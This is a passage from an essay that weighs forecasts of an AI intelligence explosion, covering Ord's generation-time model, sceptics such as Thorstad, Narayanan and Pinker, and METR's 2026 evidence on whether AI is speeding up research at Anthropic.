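The model is also narrower than the idea it represents. Ord notes that it describes an explosion of efficiency, or of labour, in which AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. But the model could be too optimistic in other ways, because its equation has no separate term for the computing that experiments use and it assumes that AI can do every part of the research. L would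 also overstate the contribution of AI researchers who chose poor questions, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists modelling research taste and vision in AI research as work still to do.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, A reaches infinity at a finite date if r is greater than 1. Ord shows that this partly results from the choice of formula. The growth of A could instead be proportional to A × log(A), for example if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose slowly, with the logarithm of the total, because researchers learn a little from one another.

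Growth of this kind multiplies the logarithm of A by the same factor in each equal period, so A is squared at regular intervals. Starting at 2, A would be 4 after one interval, then 16, 256 and 65,536. A eventually overtakes every exponential curve but is finite at every date. Ord found that Kurzweil had proposed the same formula in 2003, in an exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, because he doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

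If progress were continuous, this kind of growth would occur only under a very narrow range of conditions. Slightly stronger feedback would send it to infinity, and if ideas were slightly harder to find, it would stop accelerating. But progress comes in steps, because a better training method doesn't help research until somebody has used it to train a new system and put that system to work. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the *generation time*.

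He compares it to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. The howl seems to rise smoothly, but it climbs in steps. If the microphone and loudspeaker are 30 metres apart, each step lasts about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap. The steps in AI development may last months or years.

If every generation takes six months, there are ten generations in five years. Each can add only a finite amount to A, so A is still finite after five years, however large the additions are. For A to reach infinity, infinitely many generations must fit into a finite time, which is possible if they shorten fast enough. For example, generations of 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on add up to 24 months. But if they shorten more slowly, lasting 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year, 1/4 of a year and so on, their total length grows without limit.

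Ord proves that a singularity requires only that the generation times have a finite sum and that A grow without limit over the generations. The improvement in each generation can even shrink, provided it doesn't shrink too quickly. But if the generation times don't have a finite sum, even enormous improvements can't produce a singularity. This is surprising because most discussion of an intelligence explosion concerns how much better each system is than the last, while the time between systems matters far more to whether a singularity occurs.

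It also makes some evidence easy to misread. If each step in the earlier sequence 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 is one six-month generation, A doubles once in the first generation, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth, so the average doubling time falls from 6 months to 3, 1.5 and 0.75. No singularity is coming, because the generation time stays the same, but an observer who plotted those doubling times might conclude that they were heading for zero and that infinity was close.

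No finite run of data can confirm or rule out an approaching singularity without an assumption about what happens later. Ord says that several years of acceleration would be some evidence for a continuing explosion, but a process can speed up and then stall, or seem to stall and then recover. Small errors also matter near the borderline. With λ at 0.7, raising β from 0.65 to 0.75 turns acceleration into a slowdown, and measurements of AI progress are much rougher than that. Ord suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times, which would at least be easier to measure than intelligence.

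### What keeps a generation from getting shorter

The feedback loops in AI run at different speeds. By Ord's estimates, a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades to develop. Improving pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, takes months. An AI system can rewrite its scaffold, the software that connects a model to tools and manages its work, in seconds.

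The fastest loop, in which a model keeps redesigning its own scaffold, changes only a small part of an AI system. The model will probably find some improvements and then run out of them, because the model itself has not changed. Going further requires training a better model, which takes time even after AI has written all the code.

AI systems could work on that delay too. If each model took slightly less time to train than its predecessor, the generation time would keep falling. Ord attributes a version of this idea to Eth and Davidson, who do not suggest that such improvements could continue indefinitely. In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described an older version about hardware, in which AI systems take over the work of making faster computers. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the AI systems then think twice as fast and finish the next doubling in one year, the one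 after in six months, and so on, so the whole infinite series takes four years. This calculation assumes that all the work is thinking, but some of it, such as building a factory, would not take half as long just because the designers think twice as fast.

Once generation time reaches its floor, the outcome depends on how much each generation improves A. With a floor of one month, A grows about threefold a year if each generation improves it by 10%, and about 4,000-fold if each generation doubles it. A remains finite in both cases, but for most planning purposes the second would be hard to distinguish from growth to infinity.

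Ord accepts that self-improvement may never become explosive. If it does, he finds it plausible that each generation would improve A by a fixed proportion, and the explosion might then have several phases. At first, people would do the research and progress would be exponential at a human pace. As AI took over more of the work, each generation would take less time and growth would accelerate. Once generation time stopped falling, growth would be exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, A would level off.

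Self-improvement could level off well short of the greatest intelligence that physics allows. Silicon chips, neural networks and the available data may each impose limits far below that. Much recent AI progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming. Progress may stall in subjects without such checks, even if AI systems become extremely efficient.

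A measure of AI ability can also go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Engineers often measure reliability by the average time between failures, which is infinite for a system that never fails at a certain kind of task. Such a system has a 100% success rate at that kind of task but may be unable to do anything else.

### How large and how fast

Much of the work on these questions comes from Forethought, a research organisation. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill treat the feedback loop in AI software as the classic case and compare it with loops that involve hardware. A software-only explosion could begin sooner and move faster, because it needs no new factories.

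Its size and speed depend on how much research speeds up when AI first takes over, whether λ exceeds β, and how much room for improvement remains. Suppose that efficiency doubled every 12 months while people did the research, and that full automation suddenly multiplies research labour by ten. In the research model, if λ = 0.7, progress speeds up fivefold and the next doubling takes about 2.4 months.

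The first three doublings take about six months if progress accelerates (β = 0.5) and about nine months if it fades (β = 1). Either way, three years of progress at the old pace happens within one year. The difference is much larger over ten doublings, which take about 14 months in the accelerating case and about six years in the fading case. By the ninth doubling, progress in the fading case is slower than the human researchers' progress was at the start.

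So whether r exceeds 1, which much of the literature debates, matters less for a three-year jump than for a ten-year one. The size of the initial speed-up matters more for the three-year jump, and it depends on how much of the research AI can do.

The room for improvement limits both cases. If software can become only ten times as efficient, the explosion ends after little more than three doublings. A thousandfold improvement allows about ten doublings, and a millionfold improvement about twenty. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, handled this uncertainty with a simulation that draws inputs at random from ranges of plausible values. The range for the limits was especially hard to justify. In the online discussion of the paper, one author explained that he had interviewed various people for their guesses about how far efficiency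 could improve beyond the level of the human brain, then had others review the results. He agreed that it was a fair criticism that the range was too narrow and that a wider one would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

A wide range would also allow for smaller explosions. Nobody has built software close to the limit, so interviews may be the best method available. But any probability from the simulation then partly reflects the opinions of a small group of people who think about intelligence explosions.

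More recent work models several feedback loops instead of one. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) examines how feedback works in a network of innovation, where progress in one field can speed up research in another. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also models feedback through the wider economy, but it does not estimate from data whether acceleration would sustain itself, leaving that for future work. This gap is serious because theory can show that the answer depends on whether returns are above or below a threshold, but planners need to know which it is.

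### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, claim that a century of progress in technology generally could happen within a decade. Progress would only need to be ten times faster than usual, not infinitely fast. Ord makes the same point about AI research, where a simple tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress every year without changing the shape of the curve.

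Under Jones's equation with λ = 0.7, the world would need about 27 times as many researchers to make progress ten times as fast. Ideas would also become harder to find ten times as quickly, so the workforce would have to grow as much in the decade as it otherwise would have in the century. If the human research workforce would have grown by 2% a year, that means about a sevenfold increase. By the end of the decade, the world would therefore need about 190 times as much research labour as at the start.

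Universities could not train that many people in ten years, but AI labour could grow much faster. Suppose AI systems at first do as much research as all human researchers together, and that computing power and efficiency each double every year. AI labour then quadruples every year, passing 27 times its starting level in under two and a half years and 190 times in under four. This calculation doesn't depend on the growth exponent, so the century-in-a-decade claim could be right even if a software explosion would fade.

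The result is sensitive to λ. At λ = 0.5, the initial requirement rises from 27 to 100 times as many researchers, and the final one from about 190 to more than 700 times as many. At the assumed rate of growth, AI labour would still reach that level in under five years, so duplicated effort delays the century of progress in a decade but doesn't prevent it.

The more doubtful assumption is that AI labour can replace everything else that research needs. Suppose a new treatment requires a trial that follows patients for five years, and the design of the next treatment depends on the results. However much AI labour is available, a decade has time for only two such trials, compared with twenty in a century.

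## The case for gradual change

One reason to expect gradual change is that some processes, such as a five-year medical trial, will take just as long however capable AI becomes. Sceptics of singularity forecasts offer other, independent reasons. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, doubts that AI systems can keep improving themselves at an accelerating rate. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think society will take decades to absorb AI, even if the technology improves quickly. Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity that can rise without limit.

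### Thorstad's argument

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) divides the hypothesis into three claims. The first is that the general intelligence of AI systems will grow through recursive self-improvement. The second is that this growth will keep accelerating over many orders of magnitude. The third is that it will end in a break in human history, after which AI systems far more intelligent than people will control what happens to humanity. Many singularity forecasts, including Kurzweil's, claim less than this.

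Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI might approach the human level. He objects to the growth assumptions. Exponential growth can be slow. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, so most advocates assume growth that is faster than exponential. In an example from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months.

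Thorstad considers such claims implausible before anyone looks at the evidence, so he puts the burden of proof on their advocates. He thinks everyone else should give the hypothesis a low probability until advocates produce strong evidence, which takes more than showing that an explosion is physically possible or offering a few suggestive considerations.

That is fair to the hypothesis as Thorstad states it, but less fair to weaker forecasts. Farming and industry are loose precedents for a large jump in the pace of change, though not for growth toward infinity. Thorstad separates the hypothesis from weaker economic claims, which he calls highly contentious but worth serious consideration. A burden of proof is also of limited use to planners, who have to assign some probability to a transition whether or not its advocates have made their case.

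### Harder ideas, more researchers

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easy fish are caught first, and those left are warier and live in deeper water. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research spending (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. Rich countries increased agricultural research spending by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, but growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

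The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which treats economic growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity. If productivity halves, keeping growth the same takes twice as many researchers. The paper finds that research effort rose substantially and productivity fell sharply across a wide range of industries, products and firms. Its main example is Moore's law, the doubling of computer chip density about every two years. Sustaining it took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

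Bloom and colleagues conclude that exponential growth has depended on adding researchers fast enough to offset their falling productivity. Their finding is a strong argument for gradual change if the researchers are human, because no country can keep multiplying its scientists by 18 every four decades.

Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same decline, since the easy discoveries run out for everyone. He is probably right, and the research model in the previous section allows for this with its parameter β. But his claim is about how much progress a fixed amount of research produces, which he distinguishes in a footnote from how much research AI systems could supply. Diminishing returns slow progress only if they outweigh the growth in research labour, and judging by the chip figures, they might not.

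Thorstad's 18-fold rise in research effort covers 1971 to 2014, a period in which Moore's law implies 21 or 22 doublings of chip density. Research effort therefore rose by about 14% per doubling. If each doubling also doubled the number of AI researchers that the world's chips could run, research labour would grow by 100% when 14% would be enough to keep the pace steady, so progress would accelerate.

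The same arithmetic weakens one of Thorstad's replies to Bostrom. Bostrom models the rate of improvement in AI as design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. He assumed that Moore's law had continued on roughly constant effort, and Thorstad correctly objects that the effort rose enormously. But the correction makes little difference to the growth exponent r. If the research staff had stayed fixed, and half as many researchers take twice as long, each doubling of chip density would have taken about 14% longer than the last, so r would be 0.8. If the number of researchers instead grows in proportion to density, r rises to 1.8, which is close to the 2 that Bostrom's assumption gives and still well above 1.

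This shows that acceleration is possible even when ideas get much harder to find. An explosion may still not happen, because chip research needs laboratories and factories as well as researchers, and returns in AI software could diminish faster than returns in chips. But anyone using the 18-fold figure to argue against an intelligence explosion also has to explain why AI labour would grow too slowly to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

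### Computing power and intelligence

Thorstad's second objection to Bostrom is that intelligence does not grow in proportion to computing power. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research showing that in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, performance rose linearly while computing power grew exponentially.

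But chess ratings are logarithmic, so 400 extra points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten. A program that gains points at a steady rate is therefore improving its odds exponentially. Thorstad could fairly ask which scale measures the ability to design AI, since an intelligence explosion depends on that ability, and nobody has a good answer.

He also thinks Chalmers's comparison between Alan Turing and an average person is confused. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, yet they could not have designed a computer. If so, we can learn something about design ability from the comparison, but very little about intelligence.

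However, an explosion may not require more intelligent machines. Thorstad's evidence about intelligence and computing power has little bearing on Ord's research model, in which the number of AI researchers grows but their intelligence does not.

### How tight the bottlenecks are

Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks draws on work by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of a process but not the remaining tenth, the whole process can run at most ten times faster. Such a bottleneck rules out infinite speed, but MacAskill and Moorhouse need only a tenfold speed-up for a century of progress in a decade.

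The size of the fixed part therefore matters much more than whether there is one. If half the process stays at its old speed, the whole process can become at most twice as fast, and if only a hundredth does, at most a hundred times as fast. Thorstad doesn't estimate this fraction for AI research. He lists slow steps such as mining materials, building factories and generating electricity, and says it is implausible that all of them will become thousands of times more efficient overnight. That is a good reason to doubt an explosion that takes days, but a weaker reason to doubt one that takes ten years, which is long enough to build factories.

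Thorstad also points to physical limits. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing them closer makes overheating harder to avoid, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These problems will probably stop transistors from shrinking further. But companies can still make more chips, and programmers can make better use of the ones they have.

### AI as normal technology

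*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, is about what happens after a laboratory has built a technology. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society enormously while people and institutions stayed in control. They expect the large economic and social effects of AI to take decades.

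A new technology passes through several stages before it has those effects. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model, and innovation turns it into a product. People then have to decide to use the product, and finally they have to change how they work to benefit from it. In slides for the World Bank that share the essay's title, Narayanan gives an AI code editor as an example of a product and people making simple apps for themselves as an example of early adoption.

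Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but a good test score doesn't show that anyone can build a useful product from the model. A hospital that buys the product may still have to retrain its staff and settle who is responsible for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor analyse highly consequential tasks separately from the rest, which makes sense because a bad film recommendation does little harm, while a bad diagnosis can kill someone.

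History offers some support for expecting gradual change. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam power raised British productivity noticeably only after 1830. At first, the industries that used steam were too small a part of the economy to affect overall productivity. According to the IMF article, companies also had to reorganise, moving workers into factories to use steam, rebuilding production lines to use electricity, and changing how offices ran to use computers.

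But the delay has varied. The gains from computing arrived faster than those from steam, and the gains from AI could arrive faster again because AI can do some of the work of its own adoption. People had to redesign factories around the electric motor, whereas an AI agent can itself write the software that connects it to a company's records, draft the new procedures and answer employees' questions about them. That should shorten delays caused by a lack of technical staff, though it would do less about those caused by law, liability or distrust.

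New companies might also avoid the slowest part of adopting AI, because a firm that begins with AI workers has no old procedures to reorganise. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, suggests that automated firms will outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways. If such firms could take over an industry, how quickly existing companies adapt would matter much less. This is easier to imagine in accounting than in medicine, where a new company needs the same approvals as an old one.

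The argument also has little bearing on what happens inside AI companies, which can use their own models as soon as they have built them, without waiting for hospitals or insurers. An intelligence explosion could therefore happen while the rest of the economy was still adopting models from several years earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor would then be right about the delay, but it would still be hard to predict how long it would last once much stronger systems were on sale.

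### What changed in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept the framework. Their list of essays, *At a glance*, includes one from February 2026 on legal services, which they wrote with a third author, and one from June on why AI will not replace software engineers. But Narayanan has become more explicit about a possible exception.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, said that their reasoning would hold even if AI systems improved themselves. Many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, in laws and organisations, so a system could not remove them by improving its own design. They accepted that parts of the framework might eventually need revising, but thought this was too far off to plan for.

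In his July 2026 keynote to a machine learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example of one. He said people should take that possibility seriously, but he still expected no laboratory milestone that would suddenly put everyone out of work.

He went further in September, in a Substack note about a chart of AI's growing role in Anthropic's research. He wrote that AI already produced nearly all the code for many software teams, but the teams still needed engineers and the benefit to users was unclear. He expects other intellectual work to go the same way, with AI doing whatever people can specify as a task and people doing the essential but hard-to-define work in between. Even complete automation of tasks would therefore leave a human bottleneck.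 He makes an exception for "full RSI", or recursive self-improvement in a closed loop, which he thinks could break human control and is a good target for regulation.

The change is mostly in emphasis, but it matters. In 2025, a planner could accept the normal-technology view without having an opinion about self-improvement. In Narayanan's 2026 version, the view's usefulness as a forecast depends partly on whether companies close the self-improvement loop, which is the point singularity forecasters dispute.

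Narayanan is also partly recommending the human bottleneck, which he calls a good thing because people need enough points of contact with the work to oversee it. A company in a close race with a competitor might decide it could do without some of those points of contact. Software teams' experience is useful evidence of what companies do now, but the AI they used still had weaknesses in judgement and creativity that Narayanan says could soon disappear.

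Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis concerns the delay between AI's capabilities and their effects, so progress in the laboratory is not a good test of it. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, interest in the original essay rose, but Narayanan and Kapoor objected, consistent with their thesis, that one product release should not change anyone's opinion about the course of AI. Rapid, unsupervised use of AI in high-stakes work would be much better evidence against the thesis than an impressive new model, which would not refute it.

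### Pinker and Alexander on intelligence

In September 2026 Scott Alexander, who wrote *1960*, challenged Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker declined and published an open letter in Quillette. Alexander's reply on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, quotes Pinker's first argument, which is that predictions of disaster treat intelligence as an amount of power that increases from animals to people to an all-knowing machine. Pinker thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others. He adds that it is limited by what it knows about the world, and that new knowledge has to come from observation and experiment.

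Alexander answers that GPT-6 is obviously more intelligent than GPT-3, and that some later model will exceed people in the same ordinary sense. His argument doesn't require a theory of intelligence. He compares Pinker's position to a 2017 joke paper by Garfinkel (the critic of smooth historical acceleration) and others, which purported to prove that machines can never be larger than people because size has several dimensions. A cruise ship is bigger than a person, even though some pairs of objects are hard to rank by size.

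He also has evidence that abilities rise together. Among people and several animal species, individuals or species that do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers have found a similar pattern in AI, where a single factor accounts for about 80% of the variation in models' benchmark scores.

Newer AI models have had more training of nearly every kind, which might explain the correlation between their scores even if the abilities are separate. Similarly, older children are both taller and better at reading, but teaching a child to read doesn't make her taller. Alexander's better point is that models have often improved at skills nobody specifically trained them in. Even so, developers might reach a stage where gains in programming no longer bring gains elsewhere.

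The cruise ship example shows that people can rank two things without a precise scale, but a growth forecast needs more than a ranking. To say that intelligence will double in six months, a forecaster needs units, and the essay *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* argues that nobody has shown that intelligence has any. It criticises comparisons of AI models to children in successive school grades, which treat each grade as adding an equal amount of the same thing. This is a reasonable objection to many charts of AI progress, but it doesn't affect forecasts about things that people can count, such as the number of AI researchers a data centre can run or the output of an economy.

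Pinker's record on this subject is poor. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, a 2022 exchange published by Aaronson, Pinker was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities. Alexander quotes him in 2023 doubting that AI would improve exponentially, when models could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon. Pinker now admits that he underestimated language models, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家. His mistakes are a reason to discount his predictions about particular abilities, but they don't refute his claim about experiments.

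That claim is the strongest part of Pinker's argument, and the correlation between test scores doesn't weaken it. A cleverer researcher can choose better experiments and learn more from each one, but still has to wait for the results. Mathematics is different because it needs no observation. Alexander cites OpenAI's claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as evidence of how far AI has come, but Pinker could accept that result and still expect slow progress in biology.

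Alexander agrees that AI's improvement will level off eventually, but he sees no compelling reason to expect this at any particular point, such as just below human ability. Chess programs passed the best human players and kept improving, so human ability is not a natural limit, at least in chess. However, his argument doesn't show that the limit is high.

### Sceptics who expect large changes

Several people who doubt a singularity still expect AI to transform society. In the interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan, who calls his theory "AI as normal technology", compared AI to electricity and the industrial revolutions and said its effects would come over decades, not months or years. His interviewer, the political scientist Yascha Mounk, replied that something on the scale of electricity still seemed fairly abnormal. Mounk had a point, since the word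 "normal" makes the theory sound more reassuring than it is.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technologist Ramez Naam sees no sign of a sudden explosion but expects AI to improve far faster than nearly any other technology. The economics writer Noah Smith, who introduces the essay, is agnostic about the singularity but thinks the AI of 2040 will "look godlike" either way. Thorstad and Pinker make no comparable forecast. Thorstad's argument would hold even if AI changed very little. Pinker's letter is mainly about danger, and he takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents seriously.

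For long-term planning, Narayanan's forecast is therefore closer to a moderate singularity forecast than to an assumption that little will change. If AI transforms work as thoroughly as electricity did, over thirty years, someone who is thirty now will see the whole change before she retires. She would have time to adjust her savings and perhaps retrain, but she would still be wrong to plan on her profession staying the same until the 2060s.

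## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

AI could be speeding up research inside AI companies even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that society absorbs technology slowly. The best evidence is in those companies' own records, and until late 2026 outsiders had to rely mostly on what the companies chose to publish.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit in Berkeley that tests what AI systems can do. At Anthropic's invitation, its researchers examined the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though AI companies give it access to their models.

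METR wanted to know whether progress at Anthropic had accelerated, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether bottlenecks would soon stop it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the findings at length on his blog thezvi, writes that METR's data included test scores for unreleased models, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, the computing power used for training, headcount, spending on AI agents and staff surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews with key employees.

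Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Put another way, the models gained as much in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

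That interval covers only the uncertainty in the trend of the scores. METR also had to judge how well the scores reflect ability, and its overall conclusion was less precise. It thinks Anthropic is improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks, where a computer or a person can easily check the answer. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's further cautions that the index may exaggerate the real improvement and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If it was, part of the acceleration is a return to normal.

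The estimate also depends on which models it includes. In its own documents, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5, and of 1.7 times when it released Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three of these models finished training between July and October.

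The unreleased models affect both the size of the estimate and the case for a lasting acceleration. Mowshowitz says that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, without a lasting change in pace. He thinks the newer, unreleased models rule this out. He may be right, but outsiders can't check the scores meant to show which one happened, and a lasting acceleration would have very different implications for the next decade than a single jump.

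### What caused the acceleration

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%". If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times as fast.

The 80% figure applies to October 2026. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. This weakens the argument from timing, because something other than AI may have started the acceleration that AI now mostly sustains.

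The evidence behind the 80% is largely secret. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement quoted in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was helping, and promised Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks.

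Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust METR. One reason to trust it is that it did not simply repeat Anthropic's account. It compared the risk report that Anthropic published in August with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration. Another is that, according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. But METR's researchers disagreed among themselves about parts of the evidence, and outsiders cannot tell which parts.

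The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs, as Naam reports in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026). Their analysis does not establish how much of the gain came from AI. Their explanation is compatible with METR's finding, because METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute, and research money also pays for staff, experiments and the computing that AI agents use while they work.

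Spending on AI agents is hard to classify, because if a laboratory doubles it and progress speeds up, analysts can correctly credit either the extra money or the AI. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. That growth can't continue for long, because a share can't exceed 100%. If much of the recent speed-up came from this kind of shift in computing use, some of it will be hard to repeat.

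Naam raises a different objection, that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leading companies. A company that is behind can improve quickly by adopting methods others have already found, without the best AI in the world improving any faster. METR may have considered this in the evidence that Anthropic removed. Even so, METR examined only one company, and the acceleration there is not enough to show that the whole industry has sped up.

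### Personal productivity and the pace of progress

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double the figure they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because employees had put little effort into their answers.

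METR had criticised such surveys before. Its May review of Anthropic's February risk report found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the sample size, the wording of the questions and the difficulty people have in judging how much AI helps them (METR, 2026). In METR's own 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers thought AI had made them more productive when it had actually made them less productive.

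Even an accurate answer of 12 would not mean AI progress was 12 times as fast. People use AI most for the tasks it does well, and then do more of those tasks because they have become easier. Anthropic reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day to the company's software as before AI. METR's *Notes* summarise Thomas Kwa's argument that this implies coding agents had made each researcher a little over twice as productive. If programmers wrote the most useful code first, the extra code will be worth less than the original.

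AI research also needs experiments, which take just as long to run when AI has written the code. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that about 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside final training runs.

The same paper converts a gain in individual researchers' output into a gain in total research effort. If a company divides its budget sensibly between researchers and computing, each input's share of the cost shows how much a small increase in that input adds to the result. One estimate the paper cites puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of training a model. If that share holds for large increases too, multiplying researchers' output by 12 multiplies total research effort by the cube root of 12, or about 2.3, and a fourfold gain would multiply it by about 1.6.

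So employees can feel 12 times as productive while their company improves its models twice as fast. These figures agree only roughly, because the estimate of one third predates today's coding agents. That estimate would also be too high if experiments tightly limited progress, since extra ideas do little for a team waiting for computing time.

### How long a task AI can do alone

METR is better known for measuring the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. It records how long each task takes skilled people, gives the same tasks to an AI model, and finds the task length at which the model's success rate falls to a chosen level, usually 50%. This length is the model's *time horizon*.

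Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR needed tasks of very different difficulty to compare early models with recent ones. METR combined three sets of tests. One contains 66 small steps in software development that take people one to thirty seconds, and another contains research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

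A four-hour horizon means that the model fails half the time on test tasks that take a skilled person four hours. The model may finish those tasks much sooner, and the result doesn't mean that it could replace an employee for a morning. The horizon also depends heavily on the required success rate. For Claude Opus 4.5, it was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

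Horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have grown about tenfold a year since, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January 2026 update. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. It attributed some of the faster growth to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its successes and failures on practice tasks. Companies had been raising their spending on reinforcement learning from a low level, and they can't keep raising it as fast once it takes up a large part of the budget.

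Naam thinks these figures are very weak evidence about real research. He cites data OpenAI published in September 2026 on how often its models completed research tasks inside the company without human help. The models succeeded on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Naam estimated that their horizon at 80% success was about 15 minutes over the first seven months of the year, and July was no better than the average.

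OpenAI updated its data in November, and Google had by then published a similar chart. Naam calculated a horizon of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allowed for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for errors in the models' tools.

| Tasks | Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 | 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
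| METR's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% | 27 minutes |
| METR's tests, Claude Mythos Preview | 80% | about 3 hours |
| Real tasks at OpenAI, with Naam's adjustment | 80% | 16 minutes |
| Real tasks at Google | 80% | about 9 minutes |

The tests have not kept up with the newest models, so Naam estimated the models' test horizons from their ECI scores. Among the models METR had tested, a five-point higher ECI score went with a doubling of the test horizon. The estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon on real tasks at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google.

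Part of the gap arises because METR times its tasks using generally skilled programmers, while a specialist who already knows the code may be up to ten times as fast. A tenfold correction would leave a three- or fourfold gap, which messier tasks could plausibly explain. That remaining gap would still be a good reason not to use the test figures to forecast what AI can do in an office.

It matters more whether horizons on real tasks are growing as fast as horizons on tests. If they grow tenfold a year, they will make up a 33-fold gap in about 18 months. If they grow threefold a year, it will take a little over three years. Naam argues that the horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. But researchers choose which tasks to give the models and probably try harder ones as the models improve. That would hold down the success rate even while the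 models were becoming more useful.

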